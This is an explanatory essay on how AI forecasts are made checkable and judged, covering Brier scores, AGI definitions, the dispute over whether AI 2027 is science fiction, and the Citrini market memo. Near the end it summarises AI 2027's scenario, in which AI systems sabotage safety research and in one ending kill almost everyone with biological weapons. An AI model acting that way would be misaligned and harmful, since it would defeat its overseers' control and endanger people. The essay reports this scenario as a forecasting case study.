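# How forecasters justify concrete predictions about AI over the next decade

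## What must a prediction about AI state before anyone can check it?

AI forecasting means predicting, with dates and probabilities, what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do and what will follow from it. Researchers, company heads, economists and skilled amateurs take part. Much of the debate is about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the work people do with their minds. Some forecasters extend a measured trend. Others build mathematical models of AI research, question experts, run prediction markets (where people bet on outcomes) or write an imagined history of the coming years.

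In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that forecasts of when AGI will arrive moved from mid-century towards the near term over about five years, and that surveys, markets and models all shifted in the same direction.

A *forecast* is a claim about the future that events can confirm or refute, with a date and a stated or implied probability. A *scenario* is a connected account of one way events could unfold, whether or not its author presents it as the most likely one. Many public statements about AI are neither, because nothing that could happen would count against them.

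### From a slogan to a forecast

The claim "AI will soon replace programmers" can't be checked, because "soon" sets no deadline and "replace" could mean either that AI writes most of the code or that programmers no longer have jobs. To make the claim checkable, a forecaster has to add a specific event, a date, a probability and *resolution criteria*, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true.

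In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster gives a 20% chance that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of employed software developers will be at least 30% lower for 2030 than for 2025. A careful forecaster would also say how to judge the prediction if the Bureau changes its definition of the occupation or revises its figures.

But this version leaves out part of what the slogan means. A recession could lower the number with little help from AI. Companies could also hand all their coding to AI but keep the same people on to supervise it, in which case the forecast would fail even though the slogan would seem fairly accurate. Another forecaster might instead predict that a large software company will ship a product whose code no human wrote or read. Both forecasts are based on the same slogan, but either can come true without the other.

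In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a claim about AGI without stating how to check it. At the launch of the company's GPT-6 Astra model, he said that people looking back would date the creation of AGI to about that time, adding "I think it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. But Sarma and colleagues point out that this wording doesn't specify which tasks qualify or how many make "most".

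So the verdicts differed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, replied on launch day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the system was impressive but that its success on the ARC-AGI puzzle tests was not proof of AGI. The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, concluded that AGI was here by criteria it had written down in August 2025. It objected that Marcus was using ten requirements of his own, several of them closer to superintelligence. Forrester had at least fixed its criteria beforehand, but neither Brockman nor Marcus had agreed to them.

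Even a forecast of a test score must state how the test will be run. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 99.9% in a set-up that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard conditions. If someone had forecast that a model would pass 90% on this test by the end of September 2026, whether the forecast came true would depend on which set-up it had named.

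### A date is usually a distribution

Forecasters who name a year seldom believe in that year alone. They spread their probability over many years, and the single date that reaches a headline is a summary of the spread. Suppose a forecaster holds the following view about some AI milestone:

| Year | Chance that it arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
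| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | |

The *modal year* is the most likely year. Here it is 2027, provided that no later year gets more than 20%. The *median year* is the one by which the milestone is as likely as not to have happened. Here it is 2029, because the running total passes 50% during that year. The two differ because the milestone can't arrive before now but could take a very long time, which makes the distribution lopsided. Although 2027 is this forecaster's most likely year, they see a 70% chance that the milestone won't have happened by the end of it.

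Suppose 2027 ends without the predicted event. The 30% probability on 2026 and 2027 is gone, and the remaining 70% is rescaled to 100%. The 25% on 2028 and 2029 becomes 25/70, or about 36%, so the median is now later than 2029. The forecaster has learned only that the event hasn't happened yet. A median that moves later as the years pass therefore doesn't by itself prove that the original forecast was foolish.

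Confusing the mode with the median has already produced misleading news stories. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) centred a scenario of superhuman AI on their modal year, 2027, though their medians were later. When the group published new estimates, the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers reported a delay. The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that these reports compared the old mode with a new figure based on medians. It admitted that it had not shown its old medians very prominently. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, but measuring from the 2027 mode overstates that change by a year.

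A median alone also doesn't show how unsure people are. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on a public forecasting site, had drawn 1,674 forecasters by the end of August 2025. Their combined median was 19 April 2027. Half of the probability lay between January 2026 and June 2030, and 2.3% lay beyond 2200.

### Scoring a probability

A forecast that gives an event an 80% chance isn't obviously wrong if the event doesn't happen, because that should occur one time in five. A single outcome can refute a forecast only if it claimed certainty, and can be strong evidence against it only if it came close to claiming certainty.

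Evidence about whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate comes from many forecasts together. Good *calibration* means that events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of ten independent events and only four occur. A well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than 1% of the time, so there is reason to doubt the stated probabilities. Ten AI predictions that all rest on the same trend in computing power will tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide much less evidence than ten independent ones.

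The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

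Because the error is squared, forecasters score best over many predictions when they state the true chance of each event, and both exaggeration and excessive caution worsen their scores. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. With a true chance of 80%, saying 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, saying 50% gives 0.25 and saying 100% gives 0.20.

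Calibration is only part of this. If half the events in a set of questions occur, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25. To score well below that, a forecaster must tell the likely events from the unlikely ones. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of research on forecasting by AI systems, cites work in which a statistical correction of the stated probabilities improved the Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934. For comparison, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who answered every question with either 89% or 11% would score about 0.1. Comparing Brier scores is fair only when forecasters answered the same questions, since anybody can score well on easy ones.

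These methods of checking predictions work poorly for forecasts of AGI. The event happens only once, perhaps decades from now, and Sarma and colleagues note that experts, despite their knowledge, have no track record of forecasting it.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Forecasts of "AGI by 2030" and "no major labor impact until 2045" can both be right, because they predict different things. Sarma and colleagues separate three targets. A capability *exists* when some system first has it, probably inside the company that built it. It is in *deployment* once widely used products or ordinary workflows include it. *Societal transformation* begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, security or relations between states become large enough to measure. Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast its effects.

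For that pair to hold, fifteen years would have to pass between a capability appearing in the laboratory and its effect appearing in the labour statistics. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. But signing up for a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a factory or a law firm around a new machine, so neither case settles how long the gap will be for AI. A forecaster who gives a date for social change should still state an estimate of that gap.

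The milestones that forecasters use most often fall on different sides of these lines:

| Milestone | What has to be true | Target |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | AI systems can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, across many domains | Capability |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Capability |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or beats the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | Capability |
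| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Capability, inside one company |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely wholly on automated researchers than on the best human team working without AI | Capability, inside one company |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the economy or society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Societal transformation |

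A prediction that uses any of these terms needs to define it. AGI has at least half a dozen definitions. Sarma and colleagues define HLMI in two ways, one about outperforming humans at every task and one about carrying out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A system could meet the second definition years before the first. The way a question describes its target also affects the answers. In one survey, researchers in the same field gave median dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for "full automation of labor".

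The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder by whether a company would give up its human engineers rather than AI if it had to choose. The definition is clear enough, but no company is likely to face that choice, so somebody outside the company will have to judge what it would have done. Forecasting the Automated Coder is also different from forecasting mass layoffs of programmers, because a company could meet the definition and still keep all its engineers, since engineers working with AI may well do better than either alone.

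Agreeing on definitions doesn't settle every dispute. Sarma and colleagues also find people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and use the same data, but reach very different conclusions about the same target.

### What a clear rule leaves out

The Metaculus question on "weakly general AI" shows what a forecaster pays for a clear rule. It began under the title Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and its author conceded that it set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than a related question about human-machine parity. To count, a single system must do four things:

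- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, by holding a typed conversation that judges can't tell from a human's;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, where a reader needs common sense to see what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
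- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", which rules out four specialist programs joined together. It must be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem. A public demonstration or a credible statement by the developers is enough to resolve the question. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it.

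These criteria are definite, but they are far from most people's idea of general intelligence. A system could meet all four and be useless in an office, or write most of a company's software and fail to count because nobody had trained it on a 1980s video game. The clause about SAT exams is even odder, because the training data for a model that learned from much of the public internet very probably includes more than ten of them, and its developers have little reason to publish the number. Blockchain News reports that the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote in February 2026 that leading models had met the other benchmarks and that only the Atari game remained. He may well be right about ability, but the forecasters are betting on whether a single system meets every clause, which is a separate question.

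Sarma and colleagues argue that narrow targets of this kind probably make the dates on such platforms earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions, because narrow targets are easier to hit. That seems right about the tasks themselves, but technical clauses can delay a "yes" until long after AI has reached the capability of interest.

A harder test helps to some extent. Metaculus also has a question about when the first "general AI system" will be devised. Manifold's copy, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio in which the judges actively try to expose the machine. In 2026 Metaculus showed a median of September 2027 for the weaker question and November 2030 for the stronger one, so the date someone quotes as "when forecasters expect AGI" can shift by about three years depending on which question they use.

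The alternative is to keep the broad idea and let people judge whether it has happened. Manifold, a site where users bet play money, had a market called *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* that was to resolve "yes" if industry experts agreed that we had. One trader declined to bet because they considered industry experts biased, and asked for a test instead. Another bet "no" and cited *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified" clause, which were part of Metaculus's rules, not the market's.

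There is also a serious case against precision. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* compares it to defining happiness as the number of times a person smiles in a day, which would leave anyone who adopted the measure understanding happiness less well than before. The objection applies to anyone who reads the Metaculus date as the date of AGI, but much less to the question itself, which is still a fair way to forecast when one machine will perform four tasks.

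Some forecasters write more than one criterion for the same prediction. *Hurtling through 2026* attaches low-end and high-end criteria to dated predictions about AI. For game-making, the high-end criterion is an original text adventure, made from a one-paragraph prompt, that offers at least ten hours of play and is, in the author's opinion, as good as the admired game *Counterfeit Monkey*. The result still depends on the author's taste, but readers know that in advance.

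## Why are some predictions about AI called science fiction and others taken seriously?

People may dismiss a prediction as science fiction even if it has a date, a probability and clear resolution criteria. Some readers have called *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, science fiction, others have taken it seriously, and some have done both. *Inference Magazine*, for example, recommended it both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction.

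### Where people draw the line

Gary Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, calls the scenario a work of fiction because, he argues, it relies on narrative technique where it should give evidence. He grants that its writers "have chops" and finds their appendix on AI coding thoughtful, but he objects to how the scenario gets from one imagined system to the next. Agent-1 is great at helping with AI research, Agent-2 never stops learning and Agent-3 thinks in a medium richer than text, yet he finds no account of how anyone would build them. He expects an explanation, but the scenario moves to a briefing for the president instead.

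Marcus also estimates the probability of the whole story. He supposes that it needs eight independent things to happen, each with a 5% chance (which he considers generous). The chance of all eight is then 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. This result depends almost entirely on the 5% figure and the assumption of independence. If each step had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the answer would be 17%. The steps are also not independent, since a company with superhuman coders is more likely to get an automated researcher.

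Daniel Kokotajlo accepts part of this. In an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, published on jasmi.news as *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, he said that the probability of "literally this scenario happening is extremely small". He and Marcus disagree about how likely events are to broadly follow the scenario. Kokotajlo distinguishes scenario forecasts from fiction by the author's aim. He said most fiction is written to entertain or prove a point, whereas his team was trying to guess what would happen. He had noticed the difference at a 2019 workshop, where some people wrote timelines with dated events and others wrote about a day in the life of someone with an AI husband. This distinction tells readers how to interpret a text, but they can't check an author's aims, and someone sincerely trying to predict events can still do it badly.

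In a column that also ran in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, New York Times technology columnist Kevin Roose called *AI 2027* "rigorously researched science fiction" that uses its authors' best guesses as plot points. He thought the exercise was worth doing but doubted that superhuman coders would automatically pick up the other skills needed for general intelligence. He also warned that writers looking for drama may miss dull outcomes, such as AI that mostly behaves well. Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told him the forecast didn't seem to be grounded in any scientific evidence.

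In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called it strikingly plausible that models would be able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027. He wrote that accepting this forecast didn't require believing in science fiction: "it just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

Sarma and colleagues at RAND see some value in fiction. They point out that writers explored cyberspace, ubiquitous social media and the attention economy before any of them existed, and suggest that stories may be especially useful for thinking about breaks from a trend. This is plausible, because extrapolating a trend doesn't show when it will end. But these examples are successes that people remember, and they don't show how many other fictional inventions never arrived.

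### Method, record and continuity

Between them, these writers ask whether the forecaster explains the method, makes claims that can be checked against events, and connects the forecast to the present. They also ask who the forecaster is, what that person stands to gain, and how strange the outcome sounds. Some of these tests are much better guides to accuracy than others.

Publishing a forecast's method lets other people find specific mistakes, though it doesn't make the forecast right. In *AI 2027*, the leading company earns about $100 billion in 2027. *Inference Magazine* traced that number to an outside group, which had looked at how quickly other companies reached $100 billion and had also added up imagined replacement workers, including 300,000 customer service agents. The reviewer called this very flimsy and noted that OpenAI expected to reach $125 billion only in 2029. But in August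 2026 Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, which makes the number look less far-fetched than the method. A weak method is a reason to trust a forecast less, but it isn't evidence that the opposite will happen.

Checkable claims are more useful in the long run because they build a record. Marcus made one too, writing that there was only a small chance of reliable agents that truly advance AI research by the end of 2025. Kokotajlo suggested in his interview that many knowledgeable people avoid writing scenarios because nobody can later criticise them for what they didn't write. But anyone can attach an exact date to a wild guess, so until results come in, precision shows only that forecasters are willing to be wrong in public.

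Another test is continuity with the present, which Aschenbrenner relied on. It's sensible over short periods, when most things change gradually, but over longer ones, opposite predictions can satisfy it. One *AI 2027* author described the scenario as "a conservative position where the trends don't change ...", according to *Inference Magazine*, whose reviewer thought its pace aggressive. If trends in AI capability continue, daily life will change abruptly. It can stay as it is only if the trends slow or people make little use of what AI can do. A forecaster who appeals to continuity therefore has to say whether they expect the trends or daily life to continue.

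Aschenbrenner's phrase also leaves out a step. His lines track quantities such as the computing power used in training, not whether an AI "can do an AI researcher's work". To predict that from the lines, he has to judge how much computing power such work takes, and a reader who accepts the lines can still disagree with that judgement.

A forecaster's credentials seem to be weak evidence for a predicted date. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 dated predictions about AI, which found that experts' forecasts looked the same as those of non-experts and as past forecasts that had failed. Many of the predictions were informal remarks about vague targets, so the result doesn't show that expertise is useless. A record of earlier forecasts is more relevant than credentials, and even some critics of *AI 2027* credit its authors with a good one.

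### Fictional evidence and absurd conclusions

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, published two essays that count against common uses of the label "science fiction". In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* he argued that people shouldn't treat a story as a past case. The events of *The Terminator* aren't a sample of what machines do, because the writers chose them to make a good film. Yet people who discuss AI often treat the film as the default and adjust from there. By the same reasoning, the film isn't evidence against a machine revolt either, so resembling its plot doesn't make a forecast less likely.

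His other essay, *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, is about rejecting claims because they sound absurd. What sounds absurd depends on what people are used to, and much of modern life would have sounded absurd a century or two ago. People overlook this because past changes seem natural in hindsight.

The absurdity test is still a reasonable filter when a claim comes with no other evidence, because most strange claims are false and nobody has time to investigate them all. It works badly once there is evidence to look at, and in some cases a prediction's strangeness has reflected only how unfamiliar it was. Roose recalls that the idea of a machine passing the Turing test once seemed crazy, and machines have since passed it. Marcus lists promises that sounded fairly ordinary and failed, including that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017 and, in 2023, that chatbots would stop making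 things up within months.

In *Science Fiction Predictions of AI* (2026), the writer James Yu scored novels, stories and films on how well they matched the way AI actually developed. The highest score went to Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), whose characters spend years teaching and correcting digital creatures and later struggle to pay for running them. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer learns humour from jokes that two people have rated, much as companies now train chatbots on human ratings. But all of Yu's top five works scored zero on machines making research discoveries, and he found no work from before 2017 that predicted the path from popular chatbots to agents that produce new mathematics. The scores are one reader's judgement, made with knowledge of the outcome. They fit a modest version of RAND's claim, in which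 fiction suggests situations to think about but gives little help in estimating their dates or likelihood.

### A contest over who counts as serious

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term *boundary-work* for the way scientists describe science to set it apart from a rival. They do this to gain authority or resources, or to keep control of their own affairs. In one of Gieryn's examples, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall presented science as practical and tested by experiment when he compared it with religion, but as theoretical and pursued for its own sake when he compared it with engineering. Tyndall chose the description that suited each comparison, though neither was false.

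People who argue about AI forecasts do much the same. Marcus defines serious forecasting by causal mechanisms and explicit probabilities, which he finds missing from *AI 2027*. Aschenbrenner defines it by graphs and Kokotajlo by honest intent. Each chooses a standard that his own work meets. The standards can still be sound, just as Tyndall's science did rest on experiment. But people can also use the label "science fiction" to decide who deserves a hearing without examining any claims. The audience for this dispute included officials, and Marcus notes that Vice President JD Vance claimed to have read *AI 2027*.

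Declaring that events have already refuted a forecast can have the same effect. After OpenAI released GPT-5 to some disappointment in August 2025, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI "now effectively proven wrong". A disappointing model could reasonably make someone think imminent AGI is less likely, but it couldn't disprove forecasts for 2027 or later.

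Later events fit the advisers' view less well. Sarma and colleagues report that in December 2025 the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people nearly five hours, which was above the existing exponential trend. In January 2026 the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* quoted Elon Musk in its notes as saying that his company xAI had "a chance of reaching AGI" with its Grok 5 model. By September 2026, Forrester and Marcus were disputing whether AGI had already arrived. None of this proves that the forecasters the advisers had in mind were right, and by then Kokotajlo had moved his own median forecast later.

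Sacks had also made a narrower claim, that the leading companies' models were converging in performance and no company was pulling far ahead. That claim held up better. Sarma and colleagues describe 25 days in late 2025 when four companies released major models and each briefly led on tests before another overtook it.

### What the speaker stands to gain

Company leaders, who need investors, staff and favourable laws, make some of the boldest forecasts. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one or two years. Musk gave no probability in his remark about Grok 5, so he could call it correct whatever happened.

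A listener should learn less from a claim when the speaker has a motive to make it, although the motive doesn't make the claim false. In an example with invented numbers, a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is three years away. A company head would announce this 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it weren't, so the announcement should raise the listener's estimate only to 27%. A speaker with nothing to gain would say it 60% of the time if it were true and 6% of the time if it weren't, so hearing it from that speaker should raise the estimate from 20% to 71%.

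Insiders have the advantage of seeing models before release and knowing what their companies plan to spend. They can also help make a forecast come true, so a company head who forecasts a capability may partly be announcing a plan. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace. The industry adopted it as a target, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

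Forecasters can be sincere without being independent. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join or found AI companies, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

Marcus extends the suspicion to outsiders, calling scenarios like *AI 2027* "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic because they suggest that AGI is imminent. That may well describe their effect, but it's a poor account of the authors' motives, since Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he thought it was acting recklessly and then publicly exposed its restrictive exit agreements. Critics also have something to gain. Marcus ends his essay by asking readers to subscribe to his newsletter, which he says people who claim AGI is near don't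 want them to read. Even the RAND review is connected to the companies it discusses, because language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of its text. Its human authors checked the drafts and found no sign that the models' errors favoured one side.

### Spending as a forecast

Investment may be better evidence than talk. Sarma and colleagues call this the *market weight signal*. By early 2025, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were planning to spend more than $300 billion a year, mostly on AI infrastructure, and nobody spends that much without expecting a return. In the boom of the 1980s, when companies built "expert systems" from hand-written rules, the most ambitious single project was a knowledge base called Cyc, which received about $500 million over a decade. One year of the four companies' planned spending is about 600 times that total. It is odd to compare one project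 with four giant companies, but the difference is so large that a fairer comparison would still show a gap.

It is harder to tell from the spending what companies and investors believe about AGI. A company that sees a 10% chance of gaining $2 trillion can sensibly spend $100 billion on it, because the expected gain is $200 billion. The company would still think that the gain, whether from AGI or something else, probably won't come. The same data centres run chatbots and coding tools that customers already pay for, so an investor could support all of the spending without any view on AGI.

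Sarma and colleagues point out problems with using investment as evidence of when AGI will arrive. The companies that invest the most are often those that predict AGI soonest, so forecasts attract capital and the capital then seems to confirm the forecasts. Companies may also spend because they fear what would happen if a competitor got there first. And a few very rich companies may spend heavily whenever they expect AGI, because they have few other investments as attractive. They still rate capital investment highly for "signal robustness", by which they mean that the signal is consistent and independent, not that it predicts a date. But the signal seems less independent than that rating implies, since forecasts help attract the investment. Spending is better evidence that the computing power will exist than of what AI will do with it.

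### The Citrini scare

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), which its authors called "a scenario, not a prediction", coincided with a fall in share prices in February 2026. It is written as a memo to investors dated June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. In the scenario, companies lay off office workers and spend the savings on AI. The workers then buy less, and companies that lose sales protect their profits by replacing more staff.

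Citrini posted its report on Sunday 22 February. The next day the Dow Jones index fell 1.7%, the S&P 500 1% and the Nasdaq 1.1%, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. The report probably contributed to the fall, but it is unclear how much. That afternoon the market columnist James DePorre (2026) named it as the main reason for the selling. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". City AM also mentioned uncertainty about trade and pressure from new AI tools. Peter Williams, an analyst at 22V Research quoted by Finviz, thought that the report had set off fears that were already building.

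The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play of *The War of the Worlds*. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic. The reaction to the memo may have been exaggerated too, since a fall of 1% doesn't suggest that investors believed it. If the whole fall came from investors giving more weight to a 38% crash, they raised their probability of one by less than three percentage points (1 divided by 38).

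Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, called the memo "financial fiction" and reported objections to it from Frank Flight, an analyst at Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. Flight noted that job postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year before and that daily use of generative AI at work was stable. Those figures are evidence against the wave of layoffs that Citrini placed in early 2026. They are little help in judging the rest of the memo, because Citrini dated its sharp fall in software, finance and consulting postings to November and December. Flight also argued that replacing so many office workers would take far more computing power, raising its price until people were again cheaper for some tasks.

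His main economic objection concerns where the money goes. In Citrini's own example, a company cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Of the $30 million its workers lose, AI suppliers get half and the company keeps half. Flight says that profits are reinvested, paid out, taxed or spent, so Citrini's crisis requires labour income to collapse and the owners of capital to spend nothing. That is an overstatement, because demand can fall if owners spend a smaller share of the money than workers did, or spend it more slowly, although the difference would have to be large to cause a crash as deep as Citrini's. Lichtenberg also cites a milder possibility that Robert Armstrong discussed in the Financial Times, a repeat of the "Engels' pause" in early industrial Britain, when output per person grew while wages stagnated.

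These arguments are about a mechanism, and calling a prediction "fiction" doesn't settle them. Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, had some credentials. His firm's newsletter became the leading finance newsletter on Substack after it spotted early investments in AI and weight-loss drugs. But a record of picking shares is little evidence of skill at predicting unemployment. He also runs a research business, which benefits from attention.

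The memo does contain claims that anyone can check, some of them in late 2026. In its scenario, the S&P 500 is close to 8,000 and the Nasdaq above 30,000 by October, and that month's labour market report shows US job openings below 5.5 million, down 15% in a year. Because the memo is explicitly not a prediction, it gives no probability for any of these numbers, so they can't be given a Brier score even when all the results are known.

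## Can a detailed story also be a forecast?

Citrini Research said that its memo wasn't a prediction. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, however, they called it their best guess and gave "predictive accuracy" as their goal. In a footnote, they said they weren't trying to bring about the events they described and hoped those events would not happen.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In early 2027 its AI systems come close to doing all of its coding, and China steals the leading model. The AIs then speed up AI research, including work on their own successors, and about a year later they far surpass the best humans at every mental task. Staff find signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company keeps racing, and in 2030 the AIs kill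 almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other it slows down a little, switches to a safer way of building AI, and ends up with systems that do what people want.

### How the team wrote it

In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland, one of the writers, recalled making a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next one, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They say they had no particular ending in mind. Working forward makes that claim easier to believe, since each period has to follow from the one before, but writers who already expect superhuman AI soon will find some next steps more natural than others.

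Kokotajlo said in his jasmi.news interview that his team stopped to run war games when they reached the stranger parts of 2027. The team drew on about 25 games in all. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, 8 to 14 people play for four hours. They start in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China is running a stolen copy. In one game, the players had their AIs design a reliable lie detector, which let American and Chinese leaders check whether the other side meant to keep a treaty. But the president also used it to test people's loyalty, which led to a coup and a counter-coup. Kokotajlo said the team hadn't thought of this before. They considered copying the events of a game into the scenario, but decided to write their own and borrow ideas from the games.

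More than 100 people commented on a draft in December 2024. The team thanks reviewers including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, who later called the result fiction. Critics therefore had a chance to object, but being thanked doesn't mean a reviewer agreed. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

The team also published numerical forecasts about computing power, the date of automated coding, the speed of progress after that, and the goals that AIs would have. Some of these shaped the story much more than others. The computing figures were ready early and went almost directly into the story. For the AIs' goals, the writers listed several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely, though Lifland remembered giving it a probability of only 10% or 20%. The forecasts of dates came late and mainly explained the team's reasoning.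 Lifland said the team changed little because moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken too much rewriting. The team published a calculation of the dates alongside the story, but the year 2027 may not have come from it.

The writers had even less evidence for their political predictions. In an earlier draft, SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, became law. When that didn't happen, they wrote a future with no meaningful regulation. They have Vice President Vance win the 2028 election, which was just their best guess after asking people in Washington.

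They wrote the racing ending first and considered it the more likely of the two. Lifland said they tried for a while to write a hopeful ending in which people had much longer than two or three months to make AI safe, but couldn't find a realistic way for governments to allow it. The published hopeful ending therefore relies on luck. They included it partly because a single ending might have made them look more certain than they were.

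### Scenarios that make no claim to be likely

People have usually written scenarios to prepare for possible futures rather than to predict the future. In the 1950s and 1960s the American strategist Herman Kahn wrote scenarios of nuclear war to make officials think through situations they preferred not to think about. The oil company Shell adopted the method, and by the early 1970s its planners were giving managers several contrasting stories about the future of oil. Planners in this tradition claim that each story could happen, not that it probably will. The stories contradict one another, so most must turn out false, but they are still useful if they leave the organisation better prepared.

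*Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank CFG, uses this approach for AI. Its five core scenarios differ in whether automated research brings rapid progress or progress levels off, and in whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop the technology. Each scenario splits into two paths, which makes ten endings. CFG refined them with an independent group of experts. Choosing stories this way covers a wide range of futures, but it doesn't show whether one ending is ten times as likely as another.

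Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since written *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario it describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one plausible enough to aim for. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the writers had America make only good choices but required other countries to behave believably.

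*AI 2040* therefore contains conditional forecasts of what would follow if America chose well. For example, it estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. If the governments never try, that won't make the estimate wrong, but nobody will be able to check it.

### What each detail costs

A story comes true only if every part of it does, so an added detail can lower its probability but never raise it. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have. The chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

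| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

Even if a forecaster is 95% sure of each step given the steps before it, a story with twenty steps will probably get at least one of them wrong, and *AI 2027* has far more than twenty. Unlike Marcus's calculation, this calculation doesn't assume that the steps are independent.

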